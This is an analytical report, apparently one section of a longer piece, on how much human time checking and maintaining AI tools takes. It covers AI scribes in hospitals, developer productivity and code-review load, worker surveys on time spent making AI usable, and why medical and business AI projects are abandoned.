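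With AI scribes, relief from exhaustion may matter more than the minutes saved. At UW Health, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1 to 35.4 percent. Nearly all of the ten participants interviewed said they would be disappointed or consider leaving if the hospital took the software away. Physicians using DAX in the other randomised trial also reported less exhaustion, by 0.32 points on a four-point scale, even though they saved no measurable time. Writing a note from a draft may be less tiring than writing it from memory.

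These reports come from people who knew they had the tool, and the UW Health trial accepted only those willing to use it. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, burnout among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent in 30 days, but there was no control group. The benefit may also depend on how often clinicians use the tool. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* notes that the effects on time and satisfaction are clearest among heavy users, which most studies define as clinicians who use a scribe for 60 to 70 percent of their notes.

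*When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) cites research in which clinicians spent less time on each note but felt more mental fatigue from monitoring the AI system. Modi argues that hospitals cause this when they add AI to existing procedures without removing any tasks, and recommends putting some of the gains into staffing and training.

Whether the relief lasts may depend on how a hospital uses the saved time. A clinic could use UW Health's 20 minutes a day to see another patient and earn more, or to let clinicians finish earlier, but it cannot count the same minutes as both extra income and rest.

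## Do the savings survive in office work and software?

Software companies log much of what their programmers do, so researchers can study AI's effects more closely in software than in most office jobs. The results still conflict. One survey of office workers puts the saving at 11 hours a week, but in a well-known randomised trial, programmers lost time when they used AI.

The studies disagree partly because they use different kinds of evidence. Randomised trials assign AI use to people or tasks at random, so the result does not depend on who likes the tool. Company records and software logs cover more people over longer periods, but those people usually chose whether to use AI. Surveys are the weakest evidence, because respondents have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI.

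### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has run two trials with experienced open-source developers (METR, 2026). The first used data from February to June 2025. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reports that 16 developers completed 246 tasks on mature projects they knew well, and that they expected AI to speed them up. The trial randomly determined whether developers could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer when they could (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

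The tools have changed a great deal since then, and the second trial, which began in August 2025, estimated a time saving instead. Ten of the original developers took 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 percent less. Either result could be due to chance, since the confidence intervals run from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the original developers, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new recruits.

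METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed kept some tasks out of the trial. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine ordinary two-hour tasks on which AI saves 4 percent. AI would cut the total time for all ten from 38 hours to about 19. If the developer submitted only the nine ordinary tasks, the trial would record a saving of 4 percent.

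Some participants also ran several AI agents at once and did other work while they waited, so they could not easily say how long a task took. METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of any speed-up. The second trial therefore can't provide a reliable replacement for the 19 percent slowdown, which shouldn't be cited as a finding about current tools.

The developers recorded their own time. That should include checking and correcting the AI's code, but not the time a colleague spent reviewing it afterwards.

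### From code to finished software

Larger trials in companies have found gains. Bhati reports that developers with an early AI assistant, which suggested code as they typed, completed 26 percent more tasks in three randomised field experiments with 4,867 participants. According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), developers newer to their jobs gained more.

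After a task is completed, the code still has to go through several steps before it reaches users. Programmers save their changes in bundles called commits and submit one or more commits as a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews before the changes join the shared code. Eventually the team packages the code as a release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared them with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

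| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the people who review, test and launch it. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights, which are an assumption, shows the effect:

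Output = (0.5 × code^−3 + 0.5 × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1 ÷ 0.25, and both inputs start at 1. If the amount of code doubles while human effort stays the same, output rises by 21 percent. Even with unlimited code, output would rise by only 26 percent.

These results support the claim that human work later in the process limits the gain from faster coding, but not that it cancels the gain, since releases still rose by 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues did not measure review hours, so the limit could also come from testing or from deciding what to launch. Some of their data came from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the tools.

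### Twice as many reviews per person

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. Staff had AI tools with no spending limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the paper attributes a 46 percent increase to AI. The exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

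The company's pull requests increased 3.1-fold but its reviewers increased only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The next table applies the study's percentages to a period that previously had 100 pull requests.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

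People did more reviewing than before, but they covered a smaller share of the code and commented on less of it. The number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. Automated reviews covered 84 percent of pull requests, up from 19 percent.

Developers at the company review each other's code, mostly on the same working days they write their own. The 46 percent gain therefore already accounts for the time they spent reviewing, but not for the time the skipped reviewing would have taken. To bring written comments back to 39 percent of pull requests, each developer would have to write about eight more commented reviews a month. Assuming half an hour each, that would take four hours. Even at two hours each, it would take 16 hours, a tenth of a 160-hour month, which would reduce the gain from 46 to about 31 percent.

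Review would therefore not erase the gain at this company if the extra pull requests are worth as much as the old ones. He and colleagues found that they were larger on average and that the share of changes developers later reversed did not rise, though neither measure would reveal every fault. The gain also came with higher spending on one AI tool, which rose from US$42 to US$856 per developer a month.

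### Queues and tired reviewers

A longer wait for review does not always mean more labour. A pull request that waits three days for a ten-minute review takes ten minutes of the reviewer's time. At the company in He and colleagues' study, pull requests spent about 12 percent longer in review after their author adopted AI, but that figure includes waiting time. In public projects, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that pull requests from AI agents merged faster than those from people in every month of the study. The agents' pull requests were also less likely to get any review, so they may have merged faster partly because they were checked less.

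*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. There is no matching figure from before AI, but 56 percent said it had become harder to keep up with the volume, while 22 percent said it had become easier. Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted had become more common for 47 percent and less common for 19 percent. Some problems had eased, including repeated mistakes and authors who ignored comments. Only about 9 percent of the people invited took part, and those struggling with review may have been more willing to answer.

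Most people who used AI to review code said it made their reviews faster (68 percent) and better (78 percent), yet they found it no easier to keep up. Heavy workloads may have led them to use AI, so the survey does not show that the tools fail. AI reviewers can also create work. In open-source projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers handled 10 percent more pull requests and 14 percent more comments on each, or about 25 percent more comments in total.

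Some statistics make the loss look bigger than it is. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams. Review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output. But review takes up a much smaller share of the week than other work. If it takes four hours of a 40-hour week and rises by 50 percent, it adds two hours, while a 10 percent gain in output over the other 36 hours is worth 3.6 hours.

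In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026), a software architect says that reviewing AI code takes three to four times as long as generating it. If generation takes 10 minutes and review takes 40, the total is 50 minutes, which still saves time if the developer would have needed two hours to write the code. The saving is larger if a colleague would also have had to review the handwritten version.

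### When AI writes 90 percent of the code

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reports much larger changes. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites the company's October 2026 securities filing, which states that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, and engineers increasingly direct and review instead of writing code line by line. Anthropic sells Claude to software companies and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had good reason to present figures that impress buyers and investors.

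The filing is consistent with the other evidence. At He and colleagues' company, about 90 percent of pull requests also came from AI by April 2026, and output per developer had roughly doubled. In Demirer and colleagues' data, 17 times as much code came with 30 percent more releases. Neither of Anthropic's figures measures review time or finished products. If its engineers now spend most of the day directing and reviewing, oversight makes up most of the human labour in writing software there. They could still be doing far more than in 2024, but the amount of code doesn't measure how much more.

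### Eleven hours saved, 6.4 hours spent

*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who did most of their work on a computer. The survey ran between December 2025 and January 2026. The workers reported that AI saved them about 11 hours a week, and that they spent 6.4 hours a week making it usable, which the index calls "botsitting".

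*Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), a press release from Glean, attributes much of the lost time to AI's lack of context. Glean sells AI software that addresses this problem by drawing on a company's own data.

Only part of the 6.4 hours is oversight. Workers spent 2.3 hours giving the AI background information, which is part of using it. The other 4.1 hours went to supervising its output (2.2 hours), debugging (1.7 hours) and other tasks such as cleaning up and switching tools (0.2 hours).

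Workers' overall gain depends on whether the 11 hours they reported saving are gross or net. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* treats them as gross, stating that more than half of the saving "comes back in another form". But workers may have already subtracted the time they spent fixing AI's mistakes when they reported the saving.

The 11 hours can also be interpreted less favourably. Respondents said that AI automates 27 percent of their output, and 27 percent of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours. The 11 hours may therefore be the time that the automated work used to take, before subtracting any time spent with AI. The time spent with AI is about 17.3 hours a week, since 6.4 hours is 37 percent of it.

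| Meaning of the 11 hours | Calculation | Net hours saved a week |
|---|---|---|
| Workers already subtracted their time with AI | 11 | 11 |
| Workers did not subtract the time spent making AI usable | 11 − 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Workers did not subtract any time with AI | 11 − 17.3 | −6.3 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic. People also use AI for work they would not call automated, and 27 percent of their AI time goes into learning the tools and building agents, which may save time later. The results also vary by country. Glean's UK edition reports 12 hours saved and 6.3 spent, and its Australian edition reports 10 and 6.5. On Glean's interpretation, the net saving is 5.7 hours in Britain and 3.5 in Australia.

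The index supports the claim that people spend several hours a week making AI usable, but it does not show that this work cancels even half the saving. Some of the effort may also be what makes AI useful. People who reported gains in both productivity and quality spent 40 percent of their AI time on this work, compared with 33 percent among low achievers.

Only 13 percent of respondents said their organisation was performing significantly better because of AI, but this doesn't show that the saved time disappeared. 47 percent said they used it to do better work, and 32 percent to work less overtime. Working less overtime benefits the worker but may not visibly improve the organisation's performance.

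Other surveys also find large savings. In *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 8,989 regular AI users by the consultancy BCG, 52 percent said they saved at least eight hours a week. Agreement between surveys is only limited evidence that the savings are real, because respondents can all make the same mistake. METR (2026), which ran its own survey in May, warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

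### Work that the recipient has to fix

A survey about people's own time can miss the time their colleagues lose. Researchers at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp coined "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. The recipient has to work out what is missing, then fix the work or ask for it to be redone. In the Work AI Index, 41 percent of workers said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work they could not explain if asked.

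Suppose someone saves 30 minutes by having AI write a report, and three readers each lose 15 minutes making sense of it. The organisation is 15 minutes worse off, although the sender would truthfully report a saving.

The index groups cleaning up with switching tools, and the whole category takes 0.2 hours (12 minutes) a week. If that is right, workslop takes far too little time to cancel an average saving of several hours. But recipients do not always know that AI produced a confusing document, so they may not count the time they spend on it as AI work.

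Code reviewers can see the problem more clearly because they can ask the author about a change. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 49 percent said that authors were unable to explain their changes more often than before AI-assisted coding, while 26 percent said this had become less common. Strangers can submit code to open-source projects, and in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7 percent of respondents called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a minor or major problem.

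### Pay, hours and apps across the economy

If AI saved most office workers several hours a week, the effect might eventually appear in pay, working hours or output. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official employment records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 percent of their time, or roughly an hour a week. The study found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent.

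The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were common. Unchanged pay and hours also do not mean that oversight used up the saving. Workers may have produced more in the same hours without a pay rise, or worked at a gentler pace.

Demirer and colleagues looked for newer effects in four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps has increased since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them. Either would limit the value of faster coding, even if review took no time.

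### Why the results differ

The gains vary by task, partly because some output is much easier to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports gains of 14 to 15 percent in customer support, 26 percent in software development and 50 percent in marketing output, with smaller gains where the work needs deeper reasoning. A marketer can judge a slogan by reading it, but a programmer may need to understand several other parts of a system to spot a faulty change. At He and colleagues' company, AI raised output by 44 percent in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance.

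Expertise also explains some of the differences. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* cites a study in which novices in customer support gained 34 percent, more than twice the average. METR's first trial, by contrast, tested experts working on code they already knew well. But seniority does not always predict the gains. He et al. found no significant difference between junior, senior and more advanced engineers, and managers gained the most, perhaps because AI let people who had written little code contribute again.

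Newer tools have larger effects on coding. In Demirer and colleagues' data, commits rose by 40 percent with autocomplete and by 180 percent once developers had also adopted both kinds of agent. Results from the first generation of tools therefore probably understate how much code people now produce and how much their colleagues have to review.

Studies differ in whose time they count. The net-time formula used for hospitals applies here too, but the review term must include the time of everyone who checks the work. If AI saves an author 60 minutes on a change and a colleague spends 20 more minutes reviewing it, the team saves 40 minutes. If the colleague spends 70 more minutes, the team loses 10 minutes, but a study that counted only the author's time would still record a saving of 60 minutes.

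| Study | Evidence | Main result | Time spent by other reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | Randomised trial | Tasks took 19% longer | Not counted |
| METR, late 2025 | Randomised trial with strong selection | Tasks took 4% to 18% less time, possibly by chance | Not counted |
| Field experiments in Bhati | Randomised trials | 26% more tasks completed | Not timed |
| Demirer and colleagues | Software logs | 180% more commits, 30% more releases | May limit releases, but not timed |
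| He and colleagues | Software logs | 46% more pull requests | Limits output, but people skipped more reviews |
| Hinds and colleagues | Survey | 11 hours saved, 6.4 spent | At most a small part of the 6.4 hours |

None of these studies timed both the author and the reviewers of the same change, with and without AI. A company could do this by randomly choosing which of a few hundred changes may use AI and recording how long each person spends on them. METR's experience suggests that the hard part would be persuading developers to make the other changes without AI.

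## Why many models never reach routine use

Researchers publish far more medical AI models than hospitals use, and companies drop many of the AI projects they test. The labour of oversight could be one reason. Healthcare Dive lists the work of managing the tools among the obstacles to adoption in hospitals. But the published failure rates measure very different things, and few of the studies behind them examined why a particular project stopped.

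### Published models and working hospitals

The most thorough counts come from intensive care. *Moving from bytes to bedside* (van de Sande, van Genderen and colleagues, 2021) found 494 studies of AI models published up to July 2020. In eight, a model ran in a clinical setting but staff did not see its results, and in ten the model influenced care. None evaluated a model in routine use. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) continued the search to June 2024 and found another 1,263 studies. Only 25 of these (2 percent) had reached a clinical setting, compared with 18 (3.6 percent) in the earlier search, and again none involved routine use.

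That 2 percent is a share of publications, so it doesn't measure how many models were deployed. Berkhout and colleagues did not follow individual models, and a model from a 2021 paper could have gone into use without a second paper. They also left out models designed to work beyond intensive care, which would exclude Epic's sepsis model.

Many of the published models were probably never meant for a particular hospital. Of the studies that developed a model, 46 percent used versions of the same research database, MIMIC. A third of the studies that had not reached a clinical setting tried to predict death, compared with none of the 25 that had. More than half of those 25 analysed images or video. A predicted risk of death does not indicate what staff should do next, and *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) argues that a tool without a linked action is rarely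 ready for practice.

AI use looks much more common when hospitals are counted instead of models, because a hospital with one working tool counts as a user even if it has abandoned nine others. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71 percent of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81 percent used predictive or generative AI in 2025.

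Neither survey shows how many of the models hospitals build themselves reach routine use. About half of the hospitals using AI in 2025 had self-developed tools, but Richwine and colleagues think most of these were modified commercial products. The survey did not count in-house projects that hospitals had started and dropped.

### The business failure rates

*Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), by the research firm S&P Global, reports that 42 percent of companies dropped most of their AI projects between proof of concept, a small-scale test, and production, up from 17 percent a year earlier. The average organisation dropped 46 percent of its proofs of concept. Singh (2026), in *42% of Companies Abandoned Their AI Projects in 2025*, repeats a popular but broader version of the 42 percent figure.

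The survey ran in October and November 2024, so it does not cover what companies did in 2025. The 1,006 respondents were mid-level and senior staff in IT and business departments in North America and Europe (Johnston, 2025, *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes*). They estimated the share of abandoned projects from memory.

A company that tested ten ideas, dropped six and put four into use would be among the 42 percent. Dropping a weak idea after a cheap test can be good management. In the same survey, 60 percent of organisations investing in AI had put generative AI into production, more than the 47 percent that had expected to when S&P asked a year earlier.

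The even better-known 95 percent failure rate comes from Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, a report from the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. Because the survey was done at conferences, its respondents were not a random sample of managers.

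Sixty percent of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20 percent had piloted one and 5 percent had "successfully implemented" one. Success meant that users or executives described a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit, so a tool in daily use with modest benefits would count as a failure. The other 95 percent includes organisations that never tried such a tool. Of the organisations that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded, compared with about four in five for general-purpose chatbots.

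Challapally and colleagues describe their numbers as only directionally accurate. Fortune (2025) reports that investors took the study as an indictment of AI as a whole, which went beyond its findings.

A forecast from Gartner, a research firm, and research by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, often appear beside these figures. Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel 40 percent of AI agent projects by the end of 2027, according to Horwath HTL's *Case Study Directory*, but this does not show how many projects have failed. RAND drew on 65 data scientists, according to Singh. They can explain how projects go wrong, but they are too few to establish what share fail.

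| Source | Figure | Share of what | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkhout and colleagues | 2% | Published studies of intensive-care AI | Studies that ran a model in a clinical setting |
| S&P Global | 46% | Proofs of concept at the average organisation | Projects dropped before production |
| S&P Global | 42% | Companies testing or using AI | Companies that dropped most of their proofs of concept |
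| Challapally and colleagues | 5% | All organisations in the sample | Organisations where a task-specific tool had a marked, sustained effect |
| Challapally and colleagues | 25% | Organisations that piloted such a tool | The same organisations as in the row above |
| Richwine and colleagues | 81% | US hospitals in 2025 | Hospitals using at least one AI tool |

### Does oversight cost stop projects?

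Most oversight work begins only when people start using a system's output. Of the 1,263 intensive-care studies, 74 percent had only a prototype that had not been tested on patients from another place or period. Staff cannot have rejected those models because of time spent on false alarms. Developers might have abandoned them because they expected that work, but the reviews contain no evidence of this.

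Oversight more plausibly explains why projects that reach a pilot go no further. In S&P Global's survey, the most common difficulties with AI were lack of confidence in its accuracy and limited budgets (29 percent each), followed by staff resistance (28 percent), then customer resistance and skill shortages (27 percent each). When Challapally and colleagues asked users and executives how often they met various barriers, unwillingness to adopt new tools ranked first and concern about output quality second.

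The labour of checking could contribute to several of these leading answers, though it is not a separate item among them. People who doubt a tool's accuracy have to check more of its output, and they may resist the tool if checking takes longer than the task used to. The budget answers are weaker evidence of a link to checking, because S&P thinks budgets became a bigger concern as companies noticed the cost of software and hardware.

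Other causes have more direct support:

- **Poor data.** In S&P's survey, 54 percent of respondents at organisations with below-average failure rates considered the availability of data when choosing projects. Where failure rates were above average, 42 percent did.
- **No clear benefit.** Among organisations using generative AI, 46 percent saw no strong positive effect on any of seven objectives, such as revenue or customer satisfaction. A manager at a manufacturer told S&P that the IT staff kept slowing down executives' AI plans because they could not see benefits that outweighed the cost of integration.
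- **Missing skills.** A fifth of S&P's respondents said a shortage of cybersecurity skills had caused a project to fail or be cancelled. This comes closest to a direct answer about why projects stopped.
- **No owner.** Berkhout and colleagues cite research showing that most funding goes to developing new models instead of putting existing ones into use. When hospitals outsource a model, one group may control the data it needs while another has to keep it running, as Sendak and colleagues point out.

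Integration can also take more labour than oversight, and the hospital has to do it first. Duke's team spent over two years and about 8,000 hours preparing and introducing Sepsis Watch. If the 21 daily calls take five minutes each, including reading the chart, they add up to about 640 hours a year. Adding 144 hours of fixed monitoring and 1,800 hours for the full-time post that Duke created brings annual oversight to roughly 2,600 hours. On these assumptions, the launch took about as much labour as three years of oversight, and a hospital could easily give up before the model produces its first alert.

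The rapid spread of AI scribes is further evidence that oversight is not the main obstacle. Clinicians are supposed to check every note, yet 73 percent of US hospitals used scribes in 2025. The share of hospitals using generative AI of any kind rose from 32 to 77 percent in a year. Oversight may deter hospitals much less when it replaces existing work, as checking a draft replaces writing a note, than when it adds a task, such as answering a false alarm.

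An IT manager in health care told S&P that AI has many flaws and needs constant checking but is too useful to give up.

Oversight seems to matter more once a system is running. The hospital chatbot in Southeast Asia went out of date partly because its upkeep was cumbersome. The BioButton's alerts gave nurses at UC Davis extra work, but the hospital said it dropped the device because it saw no clear advantage in them. The effect of extra work is hard to separate from the effect of a lack of benefit, since staff will tolerate a lot of checking if it helps their patients.

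### The sepsis model that spread anyway

Epic's sepsis model spread widely even though most of its alarms are false, which suggests that oversight costs do not decide which models hospitals use. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations still used the first. The first version missed two thirds of patients with sepsis in an outside test that Abdelqader and colleagues cite.

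Epic's model comes with the record software, so a hospital avoids much of the technical work that Duke had to do. In 2024, 80 percent of hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from their record supplier. Among customers of the largest supplier, 90 percent used predictive AI, compared with 50 percent of other hospitals. Those customers may be larger and richer, but *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* still finds a gap of about 21 percentage points between customers of leading suppliers and other hospitals after adjusting for size, ownership and membership of a hospital group.

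In a 2025 survey of 233 health systems, 80 percent said existing suppliers and their partners had a significant advantage over newcomers (*AI adoption is outpacing health system governance*, Becker's Hospital Review).

Deployment is cheaper still if the hospital skips local testing. In a study by Paige Nong and colleagues, described by Healthcare Dive, 61 percent of hospitals with predictive models had tested their accuracy on local data, and 44 percent had tested them for bias. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals that used models from a health record supplier.

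The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists possible reasons for skipping the tests, including cost, a lack of technical capacity and the belief that nobody requires them. These reasons are suggestions from Nong's team, not answers from hospitals.

Chang and colleagues found that 79 percent of hospitals with predictive AI reported some evaluation or monitoring after launch. The 58 percent mentioned earlier is the share that did so for all or most of their models. Another 18 percent of respondents did not know. The survey did not measure how thorough the checks were, so a brief yearly look at a dashboard could count.

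Testing a model locally takes much less labour than integrating it. Stanford's audit took an average of 115 hours per setting, about one seventieth of the time Duke's team spent on Sepsis Watch. For a large hospital, 115 hours is a small amount of work. A small hospital may have nobody who can do the analysis, so it might have to hire a consultant or do without the model.

A hospital that skips the test still has to handle the alerts, but that work seldom shows up in a budget, so it is unlikely to deter managers. The sepsis model's spread is therefore poor evidence that oversight takes little work. It fits better with the idea that hospitals can adopt a model without knowing how much work it will create.

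### The systems that lasted

Most of the oversight hours in the earlier estimates come from institutions such as Duke, Stanford and UW Health, which have their own analysts and researchers. In 2024, 37 percent of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86 percent of hospitals in larger groups.

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews and found that research on monitoring offers many recommendations but little mature evidence from systems in routine care.

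Studies that cover only the systems still in use can underestimate the labour oversight takes. Suppose ten hospitals try the same alert system, and reviewing the alerts takes one hour a day at six of them and four hours a day at the other four. If those four drop the system, a later study of the other six will report an average of one hour a day. A hospital deciding whether to try the system should expect an average of 2.2 hours a day, with a 40 percent chance of needing four.

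Well-staffed hospitals can also make the usual time spent on checking look too high, because they do more of it than others. If six in ten hospitals carried out a 115-hour audit and the rest did none, hospitals would spend an average of 69 hours, but one that wanted an audit as thorough as Stanford's would still need 115.

Hospitals rarely publish the hours they spent on systems they gave up, so it is unclear which of these errors is larger. A hospital could collect the missing evidence by recording how much time staff spent overseeing each pilot it ends, and why it ended it. Until more hospitals do this, one planning a new system should rely on hours from its own pilot where it can, and treat figures from places like Duke and Stanford as a starting point.

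## Which people and budgets bear the cost

Two hospitals might each spend 2,000 staff hours a year overseeing an alert system, but one might pay for a new post to cover the work while the other leaves it to nurses who skip their breaks to do it. An estimator has to trace each task to a person and a budget to find out who bears the cost.

### Tracing one task

For every task on the list, the estimator asks who does it, in whose paid time, what that person stops doing, and whether anyone compensates them. It is usually hardest to find out what the person stops doing, because a roster, for example, does not record the care a nurse had no time to give.

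Suppose a nurse on a 12-hour shift receives five alerts and spends five minutes on each. If she takes the 25 minutes from other patients, the burden falls on them. If she works through her break or stays late without pay, it falls on her. If she stays late at time and a half on a wage of US$60 an hour, the hospital pays US$37.50, and only this overtime would appear on the payroll.

If a nurse swaps one task for another and works at the same pace, her wage already compensates her. She loses out only if she works harder or longer for the same pay, or finds the new work worse.

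### A hospital alert system, from nurse to patient

The table covers a sepsis alert system that flags 50 patients a day, the estimate for Michigan. The hours come from the earlier calculations, which assumed five minutes per review, ten three-minute calls a day and 144 hours a year of fixed work per model. The entries for what this work displaces are likely answers that a hospital should check with its own staff.

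| Task | Hours a year | Who does it | Budget | What gives way | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the alert | 1,540 | Nurse | Nursing | Care of other patients, or breaks | Normal wage, plus any paid overtime |
| Telephone the doctor | 180 | Nurse | Nursing | Care of other patients, or breaks | Normal wage, plus any paid overtime |
| Take the call | 180 | Physician | Medical staff | Attention to the current patient | Normal salary |
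| Monitor and maintain the model | 144 | Analysts, IT staff, clinicians | IT and quality | Other projects | Normal salary |
| Correct faults in the product | Not estimated | Vendor's engineers | Vendor | Other product work | Licence and support fees |
| Take and process extra blood cultures | Depends on orders | Nurses and laboratory staff | Nursing and laboratory | Other samples | Normal wage |
| Undergo the extra test | Depends on orders | Patient | The patient's own time, and possibly money | Rest, or an earlier discharge | None |

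Nurses work 84 percent of the 2,044 hours in the first four rows, and the people who monitor the model work 7 percent. An IT manager who counted only the monitoring could report that the system takes less than three hours a week to run. A hospital can also move the work between departments without reducing it, as Duke did when it gave the screening to rapid response nurses.

The people who do the extra work may not be the ones who benefit. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of a system that automatically called a hospital's rapid response team. The team was called out more often, and fewer inpatients died. This association does not prove that the alerts reduced deaths. If they did, most people would consider the extra call-outs worthwhile, but the team's budget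 would show only the cost.

Wang and Wang list the main cost bearers in the twelve deployments they review. Staff who use or check the system appear in all twelve, technical teams and managers in four, vendors in three and the hospital's finance department in one. Patients do not appear because they are not among the review's five groups of cost bearers.

Wang and Wang recommend asking, before a hospital expands a system, who has protected time and the authority to respond to problems, and which budget pays for hosting, retesting and repairs. Protected time matters because assigning someone a task does not free them from other duties. At Mount Sinai, a wound-care nurse who proposed a tool that predicts bedsores now trains her colleagues to use it. Scientific American attributes the tool's high uptake partly to her enthusiasm, but does not say whether she has paid time for the training.

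### The responsibility vacuum

Nobody pays for some oversight tasks because nobody does them. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts about how hospitals maintain AI. Ten worked in clinical informatics, which deals with health data and software, five worked in law or ethics, three worked in computer science, and three were clinicians. Nearly all knew that models' performance declines over time, but most of their institutions monitored AI irregularly, and maintenance tasks were unclaimed and undervalued.

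The interviewees tended to think the work belonged to someone else. A machine learning researcher doubted that checking a deployed model was a researcher's job, and thought hospital IT teams were too overwhelmed by old software to do it. Others doubted that doctors would catch the errors. A legal expert compared relying on doctors to taking every player off a football pitch except the goalkeeper. The machine learning researcher suggested a new, well-paid role for maintaining models.

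Keeping people in such a role can also be hard. One informaticist described hiring junior engineers, training them and then losing them to better jobs. The institution pays for the training, the next employer gets much of the benefit, and the remaining staff have to train the replacement.

Nearly all the failures that interviewees described were discovered by chance or through an improvised check. In one case, a hospital laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. This was an ordinary laboratory system, but an AI model that used its results would have received wrong data for all that time. Another interviewee imagined several nurses who each notice, months apart, that a tool has failed for a patient from the same small group. Each would think it was a one-off, because nobody has the job of combining their observations.

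Owens and colleagues also argue that institutions have reasons not to know about failures. A hospital that does not look for them may avoid liability for harm it can say it was unaware of. The published interviews give more direct evidence of another motive, competition. One informaticist said that people know very well about the bias in their models but do not want to be left behind.

Outsiders cannot tell whether a hospital does not monitor its AI because it cannot afford an analyst or because it prefers not to know what monitoring would find. A funder could help to answer this by offering free monitoring and seeing which hospitals refuse it.

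Owens and colleagues interviewed only 21 people, all involved in academic research. They chose interviewees for their expertise and found them through personal contacts, academic websites and referrals from people they had already interviewed. People who worry about maintenance may also have been more willing to talk. The study therefore cannot show what share of hospitals leave maintenance unassigned. It found no well-resourced maintenance plan among the institutions the interviewees described, but Mayo Clinic's daily, weekly and yearly checks show that some hospitals do assign the work.

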